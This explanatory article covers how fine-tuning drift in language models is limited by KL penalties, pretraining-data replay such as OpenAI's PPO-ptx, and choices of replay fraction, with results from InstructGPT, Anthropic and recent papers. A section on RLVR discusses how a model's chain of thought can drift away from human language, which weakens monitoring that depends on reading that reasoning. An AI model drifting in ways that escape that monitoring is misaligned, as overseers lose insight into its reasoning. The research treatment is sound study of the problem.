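# Limiting fine-tuning drift without a KL penalty: data replay, weight anchoring and model averaging

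## What fine-tuning drift is, and what a KL penalty does about it

Fine-tuning drift is the change in a language model's behaviour relative to the model that training started from. Some of this change is intended, but some is a side effect. For example, a model that learns to answer customers politely may get worse at translating French. The usual way to limit drift is to penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Lambert (2026) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most implementations of that technique still use a KL penalty.

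Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue a document but does not reliably answer a question. In Lambert's example, a pretrained Llama model given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" names George W. Bush, then continues with text about online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same next-token training to prompts paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's choices between answers to train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The language model then trains to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The newest stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses no reward model and instead rewards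 the language model when a program can confirm its result, such as the correct final answer to a maths problem.

All these stages change the same weights. An update that makes a good chemistry answer more likely also changes weights the model uses for everything else, including translation, and the chemistry loss doesn't measure the damage. Lambert recounts an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model learned to follow a route through city streets using compass directions and was then tested on directions using "left" and "right". Its per-step accuracy on the left-and-right version started at 80.8%, then fell to 1.3% after SFT on the compass version but rose to 91.8% after reinforcement learning on the compass version instead.

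The initial model, with weights θ₀, is the model at the start of a fine-tuning stage, often after it has already been through SFT. Forgetting is the harmful part of drift, the loss of abilities that the initial model had. When training on human preferences causes this loss, researchers call it an alignment tax. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the term in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People strongly preferred the new model's answers, but RLHF lowered its scores on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (picking a plausible continuation) and French-to-English translation.

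### Measuring drift

Researchers measure drift in four ways. Output divergence compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs, usually with

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) log[P(z)/Q(z)],

which is zero when P and Q agree everywhere and grows as P puts weight where Q puts little. It is not symmetric: "forward" KL takes the initial model as P, "reverse" KL takes the fine-tuned one. Loss on old data is the fine-tuned model's prediction error on the kind of text it met earlier. Benchmark scores count right answers on tests of older skills. Weight distance leaves behaviour aside and measures the size of θ − θ₀.

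These measures can disagree badly. Suppose a test question has two options, and the initial model gives the right one a probability of 51% while the fine-tuned model gives it 49%. The forward KL is only 0.0008 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural) and the loss on the right answer rises by 0.04, but the benchmark answer changes from right to wrong. If the probability on another question falls from 99% to 60%, the KL is 0.46 nats and the loss rises by 0.50, but the benchmark score stays the same. Weight distance can be large even when none of the other three measures changes. In a network of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero, one can double every weight (and the bias) going into a unit and halve every weight coming out. This moves the parameters a long way but leaves the outputs exactly the same.

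In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested how well different measures of drift predict forgetting. They trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how much it forgot about the clothing. Forward KL from the initial model, measured on the new task, accounted for nearly all the variation in forgetting (R² of 0.96). Weight distance accounted for much less (R² of 0.34 to 0.58, depending on the norm). In some runs the weights moved far and the network forgot little, and in others the reverse happened. For language models, the R² for KL dropped to 0.71.

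That is still a fair predictor, but not in every case. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) repeated the check on two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. On one dataset, higher KL went with more forgetting of instruction-following and maths. On a second dataset, made up of biomedical questions, the correlation was often negative. Neither result is firm, because each combination had only six data points.

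*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) measured drift during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It used answers to a single task, extracting information from text. Mean KL rose from 0.022 to 0.083 nats per token and then levelled off. The drift looks mild on this task, but the paper warns that it may be larger on others.

### Trade-off curves

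Every method of limiting drift has a strength setting, and at full strength it prevents forgetting by preventing the model from learning anything. A forgetting score on its own is therefore close to meaningless. Suppose method A gains ten points on the new task and loses four on old ones, while method B gains six and loses one. B forgets less, but A at a lower setting might also gain six and lose only half a point. Checking this requires running both methods at many settings, plotting new-task performance against retained ability, and comparing the outer edges of the two sets of points. Each edge is a trade-off curve, or Pareto front, made up of the points where no further gain on the new task is possible without more forgetting.

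Shenfeld and colleagues did this for SFT and reinforcement learning, training dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model under different settings. At equal new-task accuracy, reinforcement learning kept more of the old abilities. The gap was widest in maths, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop in old abilities.

Their reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. They argue, with a proof for a simplified case, that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT because the model trains on its own samples, so each update reweights answers it already gives, while SFT pulls it toward whatever the dataset contains. In the toy setting, they also computed the set of correct labels closest in KL to the initial model, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore limits drift somewhat even without a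 penalty, so an experiment that credits a penalty with preventing forgetting needs a comparison run without one.

### The penalised objective

In reinforcement learning the model under training is the policy, π(y|x), a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. With a KL penalty, training maximises the average of

r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

over the training prompts and over responses that the policy itself writes. Here r(x,y) is the reward. The reference model π_ref is usually a frozen copy of the initial model. The logarithm compares how likely the two models find the same response, and β sets the price of a difference. If the policy has made some response twenty times as likely as the reference model does, the logarithm is about 3, and at β = 0.1 the response must earn 0.3 more reward to be worth it. Where the policy has become less likely than the reference to give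 a response, the term turns into a small bonus. Averaged over the policy's own responses the logarithm is the reverse KL, which is never negative.

Ouyang and colleagues applied this penalty to each token, with their SFT model as the reference. They said it was there to limit over-optimisation. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy trained hard enough to maximise the reward finds answers that score well but read badly. Retaining old skills was a side benefit. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) uses the penalty outside reinforcement learning, adding β times the same divergence to the ordinary SFT loss.

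The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The best policy under the penalty is the reference model with its probabilities tilted toward reward, and a smaller β tilts them more steeply.

### The blind spot

The objective computes both averages over the training prompts. If these include no translation prompts, the policy can lose its ability to use French without increasing the penalty.

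InstructGPT is a real example, or close to one. Over 96% of its prompts were in English. When labellers sorted a large sample by use, 45.6% were generation and 12.4% were open question answering. Translation had no category of its own, so any translation prompts must have been counted under "other" (3.5%) or spread among the remaining categories. Only 2.6% involved answering questions from a supplied passage, the skill that SQuAD and DROP test. The runs that got worse at translation and reading comprehension had a KL penalty throughout, and increasing β did not fully reverse the decline.

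*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) puts the point formally. It considers GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt, and notes that its KL term covers only inputs from the current task. The term can therefore prevent forgetting only when new inputs resemble old ones. What does limit forgetting is divergence on the *old* task. If D is the average KL per token there, H the length of a response in tokens and B the range of the reward, then

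change in average reward on the old task ≤ B √(H·D/2).

The bound is loose. With responses of 200 tokens and a KL of only 0.01 nats per token, the right-hand side already equals B, the whole range of the reward, so the bound rules nothing out. It still shows which quantity to control, and doing so requires old prompts or a substitute for them.

This is still compatible with the finding that KL on the new task predicts forgetting. All tasks share weights, so a policy that has moved little on the training prompts has often moved little elsewhere too, which is how the penalty gives old skills some protection. That protection isn't guaranteed, and the biomedical result above may be a case where it fails.

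Even on the training prompts, the penalty does little to prevent some drift, and *ARMOR* (2026) attributes this to the direction of the divergence. Reverse KL penalizes the policy for writing things the reference model would not, but penalizes it only slightly when it stops writing things the reference model would. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by either of two valid proofs, half the time each, and the policy comes to use only one of them. The reverse KL is log 2, about 0.69 nats, which is a trivial penalty at the values of β now common, while the forward KL is infinite.

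### Memory, and a ceiling on reward

The reference model is a second model that takes up memory. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the KL term only because the policy and reference models did not fit together on the project's two H100 processors. Training with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, can avoid storing a second model. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) gets its reference model by switching the add-on off.

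The other drawback is that the penalty limits how accurate the policy can become. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the reference model is right 1% of the time. By the exact solution above, the best possible policy is right 2.7% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.2 and 99.6% at β = 0.1. Its accuracy stays below 100% for any positive β. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that such a gap exists whenever the reference model is imperfect. It proposes a penalty that preserves only the relative probabilities of correct answers, so their total probability can grow freely. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) concludes more broadly that, under a strong penalty, reinforcement learning can make a rare good answer common but does not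 search far beyond what the reference model already produces.

### Recipes that drop the penalty

Several recent recipes for training reasoning models omit the KL term. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of open models, calls this common practice and reports that it lets the policy move more freely without over-optimising or becoming unstable. In *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026), removing the term raised average scores on maths and science tests by 2.4 points for one model and 1.9 for another. In *Kevin* (2025), on training a model to write programs for graphics processors, reward levelled off with β = 0.001 but kept climbing with β = 0. The ceiling described above is unlikely to be the cause, because it is almost 100% at such a small β, though this estimate is rough because GRPO rescales rewards. The paper's explanation is that the penalty slowed learning.

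Others have kept the KL penalty, at least for a while. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), from NVIDIA, says that dropping it may suit a raw pretrained model, but keeps a small one (β = 0.0001) because its training starts from a model that can already reason. NVIDIA's team found that without some restraint, the policy's answers lost variety too early. They also found that the KL term grew until it dominated the loss and learning stalled, so they reset the reference model.

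Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, made the opposite choice at each point. They began training their trillion-parameter model from raw pretraining with a KL penalty, also at 0.0001. After retraining the model on its own best reasoning, they removed the penalty as a needless restriction, because the model now had a strong starting point. When they left the penalty out of the first stage in a test on a smaller model of 104 billion parameters, the probabilities computed by the training software and the sampling software drifted apart, and the reward collapsed. In that test, the penalty did more to keep training numerically stable than to preserve old skills.

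So the rule of thumb for when the KL penalty can be dropped does not hold across the two recipes. Whether a run needs the penalty probably depends on what else keeps it stable. The ablations behind these choices report reward, stability and reasoning scores, but they don't show how dropping the penalty affects the model's French.

### Rewarding only the final answer

RLVR also leaves room for drift in the chain of thought, because the reward depends on the final answer and not on the reasoning before it. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) ask how far this reasoning can depart from human language. This matters for safety because people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning need to be able to understand it. They measure drift from human language rather than from the initial model, defining it as the average, over prompts, of KL(P_human‖π), where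 P_human is a fixed but unknown distribution of human reasoning and answers.

The paper's first theorem treats an RLVR run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, and shows that language drift along such a sequence has no upper limit. The proof constructs an example by mixing the initial model with a second model that writes, for each prompt, the chain of thought a human would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. As the second model's share approaches one, reward does not fall, and the probability of ordinary human reasoning goes to zero.

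For SFT, by contrast, Sullivan and Koller prove that drift has a finite bound, though the bound may be enormous. In their model, an SFT run never increases its loss on a fixed dataset, and that dataset is a finite distance from human language, which limits how far the policy can drift. These results concern how much drift each kind of training permits. They state explicitly that RLVR need not cause drift, and that a given SFT run may drift more than a given RLVR run.

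A KL penalty restores a bound on language drift. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy gives every response at least exp(−1/β) times its reference probability, so its language drift exceeds that of the reference model by at most 1/β nats per response. This limit is 10 nats at β = 0.1, but 10,000 nats at NVIDIA's β of 0.0001, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

The third theorem states that for any limit on language drift, some looser limit allows a strictly higher maximum reward. This is weaker than it sounds, because the divergence can be infinite even if the chain of thought reads like ordinary human writing. The policy with the highest reward puts all its probability on one answer per prompt, while human language gives other answers some probability, and that difference alone makes the divergence infinite. Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can occur entirely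 in the answers. They reply that on problems humans get wrong, human-like reasoning followed by a right answer would mean that the words had changed their meaning. They do not establish how much reward is lost by limiting drift.

Their experiments relate only to the first two theorems. They trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and had other models guess each final answer from part of the working. For Llama and Gemma, the working was harder to follow after RLVR than after SFT. For Qwen there was almost no difference, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop once it had answered. These results fit their hypothesis that language drifts when a model has to discover new behaviour, but not when training only brings out behaviour it already had, though they come from one dataset and three very small models.

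### Where else a restraint can act

The KL penalty constrains the model's outputs only on the prompts used in training. Trainers can instead change the data, mixing in earlier material so that it includes translation. During training, they can penalize the weights' distance from θ₀ or periodically move the weights back toward it. After training, they can average the new weights with the old ones or with those from other runs. They can also keep the KL penalty but update the reference model.

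## Mixing pretraining data into RLHF

When the training prompts contain no French, the most direct way to protect a model's French is to keep training it on text that includes French. OpenAI used this approach for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues first trained models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much one update can change the probability of a response. These models got worse at reading comprehension and translation. The team then added next-token training on GPT-3's original data to every update and called the result PPO-ptx, which is the version they refer to as InstructGPT.

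### The added term

PPO-ptx training maximises

E[r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x))] + γ E[log π(z)].

The first term averages the KL-penalised reward from the previous section over customers' prompts x and the policy's own responses y, with the SFT model as the reference. The second term is an average over passages z of pretraining text, weighted by γ. Setting γ to zero gives plain PPO.

The new term is a KL divergence in disguise. If p is the distribution of pretraining text and H(p) its entropy, then

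E[log π(z)] = −H(p) − KL(p‖π).

Training cannot change H(p), the entropy of the pretraining text, so maximising the pretraining term means minimising the forward KL from that text to the policy. PPO-ptx therefore restrains the policy with a reverse KL on customers' prompts and a forward KL on pretraining text. The forward KL needs no second model in memory, because the text serves as the reference. It pulls the policy toward the text rather than toward θ₀, so the policy can end up fitting some of that text better than the initial model did.

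### One update

Each round starts with 512 prompts. The policy generates a response to each, the reward model scores the responses, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty token by token. Another network, the value function, predicts the score. The update makes a response more likely if it scores above the prediction and less likely if it scores below.

The code splits the 512 responses into eight minibatches of 64. For each minibatch, it computes the gradient of the reward part, which is the direction to move the weights to earn more reward. It then computes the gradient of the log-likelihood of some pretraining passages, multiplies it by γ, adds it to the same buffer, and moves the weights along the sum. The pretraining gradient opposes changes that would earn reward but make French text less predictable, and it has little effect on changes that affect only how the model answers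 customers.

OpenAI set γ to 27.8 and β to 0.02, and used eight pretraining examples for every response, or 512 for each minibatch of 64. The whole run of 256,000 responses used about two million pretraining examples. The right value of γ depends on the units of the reward, but the same value worked for models from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters.

With γ fixed, using more pretraining examples per response makes the pretraining gradient less noisy without making it stronger on average. At four examples per response, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training, so the mixing wasn't preventing drift. Using 32 examples per response gave better human ratings in preliminary tests but made training several times slower. The compromise was eight, which doubled the training time. The extra computation was manageable in 2022, when the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx run used 60 petaflop/s-days,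 against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. It would be a greater burden in a recipe that spends a large part of its computation on reinforcement learning.

Mixing in pretraining data also made training more stable. For the 1.3- and 6-billion-parameter models, plain PPO diverged at every learning rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶, while PPO-ptx was less sensitive to the learning rate.

Plain PPO and PPO with replay both started from an SFT model whose training data included 10% pretraining text, so plain PPO is not a replay-free baseline. Both also used a running average of the weights. The comparison therefore measures what replay during reinforcement learning adds to these other restraints.

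### How much came back

The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension and are scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The translation score, BLEU, measures overlap with a reference translation. Few-shot prompts include worked examples, unlike zero-shot prompts. The last column shows how much of the gap between GPT-3 and plain PPO closed when pretraining data was mixed in.

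| Test | Setting | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Gap closed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SQuADv2 | few-shot | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 101% |
| DROP | few-shot | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% |
| French to English | few-shot | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 76% |
| SQuADv2 | zero-shot | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 | 78% |
| DROP | zero-shot | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 | 15% |
| French to English | zero-shot | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 | 69% |

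On HellaSwag the mix did better than restore the old score. Few-shot accuracy was 79.1% for GPT-3, 75.9% for PPO and 82.0% for PPO-ptx.

The mix did poorly on zero-shot DROP, and the smaller models show the same pattern more broadly. Given worked examples, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 48.1 on SQuADv2 after plain PPO and 58.3 after PPO-ptx, close to GPT-3's 58.9. Without examples, it scored 45.4 and 45.5, against 52.0 for GPT-3, so the mix recovered almost none of the loss. Answer format may explain some of this. A model trained to please customers may answer in a full sentence when the reference answer is two words, and the extra words lower F1. Worked examples show the model what form of answer to give. If so, part of the zero-shot "tax" is a change in answer style, which pretraining text would be unlikely to reverse.

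The protection also wore off with longer training. When OpenAI trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, the model's scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and then fell slightly below them. A fixed γ slows the decline but doesn't guarantee a minimum score.

### What the mix gave up

Raising γ lowered the reward on held-out prompts, but human ratings didn't depend much on the exact value of γ. People rated PPO and PPO-ptx about equally, except on prompts that customers had written for the older GPT-3 models, where the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse.

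Truthfulness fell more under PPO-ptx. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common myths. In the plain question-and-answer format, the 175-billion-parameter model gave true answers 75.5% of the time after PPO and 71.2% after PPO-ptx. When the prompt also told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, the figures were 94.4% and 61.0%. At 1.3 billion parameters, PPO-ptx scored 29.7%, below both plain PPO (54.6%) and the original GPT-3 (31.2%).

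Other models graded these answers, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this automatic grading overstated the gains of their PPO models, so some of the gap may be an artefact. The drop at the smallest size is probably real, because human graders also rated that PPO-ptx model slightly below GPT-3. The one exception was the 175-billion-parameter model given the cautionary instruction without the question-and-answer examples, where the share of answers both true and informative rose from 38.2% to 49.4% with the mix.

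A loss of truthfulness is to be expected, because the term rewards the model for predicting web text, myths included. A less obvious effect is that the term returned the model's scores on two bias tests almost exactly to GPT-3's. Winogender presents two versions of a sentence that differ in a pronoun and measures how evenly a model splits its probability between them, with 1 bit meaning an even split. GPT-3 scored 0.735, PPO 0.618 and PPO-ptx 0.737. On a similar test, CrowS-Pairs, the scores were 0.410, 0.326 and 0.413. The mix restored GPT-3's habits, wanted or not, along with its skills. OpenAI's team suggested filtering toxic material out of the mix or adding synthetic instructions to it.

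### Why a stronger KL penalty was no substitute

OpenAI tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace the pretraining mix, using the 1.3-billion-parameter model. With the KL coefficient β at its default, setting the pretraining coefficient γ to 20 or more recovered the performance losses on SQuADv2 and DROP, with only a small drop in reward for a well-chosen value. The team then set γ to zero and raised β as far as 2.0, which is 100 times the default. The losses remained, and reward fell sharply. No value of β in the sweep matched the mix's combination of reward and retained skill. The gap between the methods was clear, though the test covered only one model size and two benchmarks.

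In the sweep, the team used the pretrained GPT-3 as the reference model, and they reported similar results with the SFT model, so the choice of reference doesn't explain the failure. It could have mattered because supervised training may already have done some damage, and a penalty toward the SFT model could at best preserve what that model still knew.

This is because, as described earlier, the KL penalty covers only customers' prompts, however large β is, while the pretraining term also covers text such as a French newspaper article. If the policy's probability for the correct next word in that article falls from 50% to 5%, the loss on that word rises by 2.3 nats, and the next gradient pushes the probability back up.

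*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) isolates the two mechanisms in a toy model with one old behaviour, p_o, and one new behaviour, p_n. Training by maximum likelihood on new data alone drives the weight on the old behaviour to zero, even though the model could represent both. If old data make up a share λ of the training set, the optimal weight on the old behaviour is λ. KL-regularised reinforcement learning instead minimises a reverse KL toward a target, αp_o + (1−α)p_n, that already contains the old behaviour. This preserves old behaviour only where the target includes it, and InstructGPT's target, defined on customers' prompts, included very little translation.

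The KL penalty was still useful with the pretraining mix in place. Human ratings were best at a β of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. Pretraining text contains little about what makes a good reply to a customer, so mixing it in can't stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. The penalty guards against that, and the mix preserves skills that the prompts don't cover.

These experiments compare the mix only against a KL penalty. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) later compared replay with weight averaging, using OpenLLaMA.

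### Anthropic's larger models showed no tax

Anthropic published a seemingly contrary result the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, without any pretraining mix and tested them on general knowledge, science questions, trivia and passage completion. The small models lost accuracy. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters gained accuracy zero-shot and held steady few-shot on every benchmark except TriviaQA. Bai and colleagues put the dividing line at about 10 billion parameters and warned against drawing conclusions about alignment from small models alone.

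The KL penalty was too small to explain this result. Its coefficient was 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty seldom exceeded 0.1. On Bai and colleagues' reward scale, a difference of 0.1 means people would prefer the higher-scoring response about 52.5% of the time. They thought the penalty might be wholly unnecessary.

They also tested what happens to a skill that the RLHF prompts barely cover. They took models already fine-tuned on Python code and gave them the same conversational RLHF, with almost no code in the prompts and no replay. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the small models got worse and the large ones improved modestly, though giving the original code model a suitable prompt worked slightly better than RLHF.

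OpenAI's and Anthropic's results probably differ in good part because they used different tests. Anthropic's tests didn't include translation, SQuAD or DROP, so its largest model, with 52 billion parameters, could have lost much of its ability to translate French without any effect on its scores. Model size alone can't explain the difference, because OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model was more than three times as large and lost 18 points on SQuADv2.

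Both teams tested HellaSwag, and their results conflict. Anthropic's large models improved, while OpenAI's got worse under plain PPO. OpenAI's supervised stage may explain the difference, since its separate SFT baseline scored 74.1% on few-shot HellaSwag, already below GPT-3's 79.1% and slightly below plain PPO's 75.9%. Anthropic skipped training on human demonstrations and used only context distillation, which teaches a model to behave as if a fixed prompt stood before every conversation. This explanation doesn't extend to SQuADv2, where the SFT baseline scored 65.9 and plain PPO 52.0. The baseline is also an imperfect stand-in for the model that PPO started from, which had fewer passes over the demonstrations and some pretraining text mixed in.

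The threshold of 10 billion parameters is also uncertain. Anthropic collected nearly all its human feedback on responses from 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models learned from judgements about text unlike their own, which Bai and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for the difference. They also note that their multiple-choice format helps large models and hurts small ones, which makes some improvements with size look more sudden than they are.

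### Replay in recent reinforcement learning

Recent recipes differ on whether reinforcement learning needs earlier data. Some evidence suggests that it needs less protection against forgetting than supervised training. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the two on Llama and Qwen models, using instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic tasks. Reinforcement learning forgot less while learning the new task as well or better. They attributed the advantage to training on the model's own samples, not to the KL penalty, in agreement with Shenfeld and colleagues. Forgetting can still be substantial, however. InstructGPT's policy also trained on its own samples, but with plain PPO it ended up far behind GPT-3 on translation.

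At least one very large model has since used OpenAI's method. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, trained on many kinds of task in a joint reinforcement-learning stage. According to an online summary titled *kimi K2*, that stage includes a PTX loss to preserve knowledge from high-quality pretraining data. This shows that the method was still in use three years after InstructGPT, but not how much it contributed.

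Its successor, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters introduced in *Kimi K3* (2026), divides post-training differently. According to independent notes on *Kimi K3*, Moonshot followed SFT by training nine separate experts with reinforcement learning, each for a particular domain and level of effort. It then combined them by on-policy distillation, in which a single student model writes responses and learns from the probabilities the experts assign to them. Separate runs keep training in one domain from overwriting another, but on their own they don't protect a skill that all the experts have lost.

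A third approach adds supervised training only when the model seems to need it. To reduce forgetting in agents that learn a series of tasks, *TSRL* (2026) adds supervised updates to reinforcement learning when a trigger based on the state of training fires, and anneals them as training proceeds. PPO-ptx, by contrast, computes a pretraining gradient at every step, whether or not the model is forgetting anything. *TSRL* also cites Cascade RL, a multi-domain recipe whose developers had to remove overlapping prompts between stages to prevent interference, and concludes that forgetting remains a practical concern even with reinforcement learning.

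OpenAI could replay GPT-3's training data because it had built the dataset, but a team that starts from someone else's model often can't get the original data. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a data mixture for fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super, whose post-training data are public. The mixture combines some of those original examples with new ones that the unmodified model generated. Anyone who can run a model can generate examples this way, even without its original training data.

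## Choosing what to replay and how much

Replaying old data makes fine-tuning longer if the amount of new data stays the same. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, note that if a fraction ρ of the steps go to old data, training takes 1/(1−ρ) times as many steps. A replay fraction of 1% adds about 1% to training, 20% makes it 1.25 times as long, and 65% makes it nearly 2.9 times as long. They consider this acceptable because fine-tuning is seldom short of computing power. A team that can't run the extra steps can hold the total fixed, but then every replayed passage replaces a new one.

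When the replay loss has its own weight, as in PPO-ptx, replay's influence depends on that weight as well as on the fraction of replayed data. A larger weight can make up for a smaller fraction, though the replay gradients are then noisier.

### How little can be enough

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how forgetting depends on the replay fraction. They pretrained five models, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on web text, then fine-tuned them on twelve kinds of text, including arXiv papers, emails and computer code. They varied the amount of new text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the replay fraction from 0 to 5%, which made 1,500 runs. From each run they took the version of the model that best predicted unseen text of the new kind, just before overfitting set in, and measured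 its loss on pretraining text. The results fit the formula

L = L₀ + A · D^b / [(1 + Bρ) · N]^a + E.

L₀ and L are the losses on pretraining text before and after fine-tuning, D is the number of distinct new tokens and N is the number of parameters. A, B, E, a and b are positive constants, which Bethune and colleagues fitted separately for each kind of text. More new text means longer training and more forgetting, while a larger model forgets less. Replay appears only in the factor 1 + Bρ, which multiplies N, so in the formula it has the same effect as a larger model. They interpret this to mean that replay reserves part of the network's capacity for the old text, and that this part works B times as efficiently because its features already suit the task.

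More replay does not reduce the constant E. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Pretraining ends with very small updates, and fine-tuning starts again with larger ones, which undoes some of the benefit of the small updates even if the data are the same.

For arXiv papers the constants are A = 1523, B = 544, a = 0.74, b = 0.30 and E = 0.06. Take the smallest model and the largest dataset, with no replay. The middle term is

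1523 × 30,000,000^0.30 / 41,000,000^0.74 ≈ 1523 × 175 / 430,000 ≈ 0.62,

so the formula predicts that the loss on pretraining text rises by 0.68 nats. With 1% replay, 1 + Bρ is 6.44, as if the model had 264 million parameters. The middle term shrinks by a factor of 6.44^0.74, or about 4, and the predicted rise is 0.22 nats. One replayed passage in a hundred therefore prevents about two-thirds of the forgetting. Going to 5% halves what remains. The largest model needs much less help, with a predicted rise of 0.11 nats without replay and 0.07 with 1%, nearly all of which is E. These figures are approximate, because the paper gives its exponents to two decimals and rounding alone could move the middle term by almost a fifth.

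The formula's average error is 0.49% of the total loss, or 0.015 nats if the loss is about 3 nats. That is small compared with a rise of 0.68 nats, but not compared with a rise of 0.07. When the team fitted the constants only on models of up to 334 million parameters and datasets of up to 3 million tokens, the formula predicted the larger runs with an average error of 0.83%.

Replay helped most with text unlike the pretraining data. B was 9,135 for a collection of maths problems and 287 for Wikipedia. The absolute amounts of old text were tiny. In one run with 1% replay, the model reached its best point after about 1,800 steps, when it had seen only 600,000 tokens of old text. The old text does need to be varied. When the team trained the smallest model on a lot of new text and a small fixed stock of old text, the stock was repeated many times, and the model overfitted to it and forgot more.

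*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) explains that so little replay can suffice because learning something new is usually harder than retaining it afterwards. Replay does less in the previous section's toy model, where 1% old data leaves the old behaviour with 1% of the weight, because the two behaviours compete for the same probability. An arXiv paper and a cookery page mostly don't, because the opening words show which kind of text it is, and a model with enough capacity can learn to predict both. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) also argues on theoretical grounds that replay shifts training to converge at a point where old knowledge survives.

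### Longer training needs more replay

The 1% figure comes from short fine-tuning runs. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 12 billion parameters on roughly 12 billion tokens each, enough that fine-tuning becomes continued pretraining. The table shows their results for Nemotron-12B, whose developer, NVIDIA, has released its pretraining data. All rows within a domain use the same total number of training tokens. The last column is the average drop in accuracy across four groups of multiple-choice tests.

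| New text | Replay fraction | Loss on new text | Rise in loss on old text | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Legal | 0% | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| Legal | 10% | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| Legal | 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| Legal | 50% | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| German | 0% | 1.793 | 0.407 | 9.6 |
| German | 17% | 1.810 | 0.122 | 6.7 |
| German | 32% | 1.813 | 0.077 | 4.9 |
| German | 65% | 1.872 | 0.051 | 2.9 |

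Even with 10% replay, the model trained on legal text lost 6.7 points. Thede and colleagues didn't try fractions below 10%, so the table isn't a direct test of the 1% rule, but it shows that the formula above doesn't extend to this run. With the constants for legal text, the formula predicts a rise of about 0.09 nats without replay, but the measured rise was 0.55. The run used about 160 times as much new text as any run used to fit the formula and a model nine times as large, with a different architecture and different pretraining data. The 1% rule is well supported for fine-tuning on up to 30 million tokens, but it isn't much of a guide beyond that.

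The table also shows that the model learns less from the new text when the replay share is large. Before training, its loss on German text was 2.478. At 65% replay, that loss fell about 12% less than it did with no replay. Training on more tokens can make up most of the difference. When the team doubled the number of tokens at 65% replay, the final German loss was 1.808 instead of 1.872, about the level of the shorter 17% run. The rise in loss on old text stayed at 0.051, but the drop in accuracy grew from 2.9 to 3.9 points. When there is little new data, a much smaller share can be too large. Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned on 900,000 tokens of email and found that the loss on new email first fell and then rose as the replay fraction grew, although they never went above 5%.

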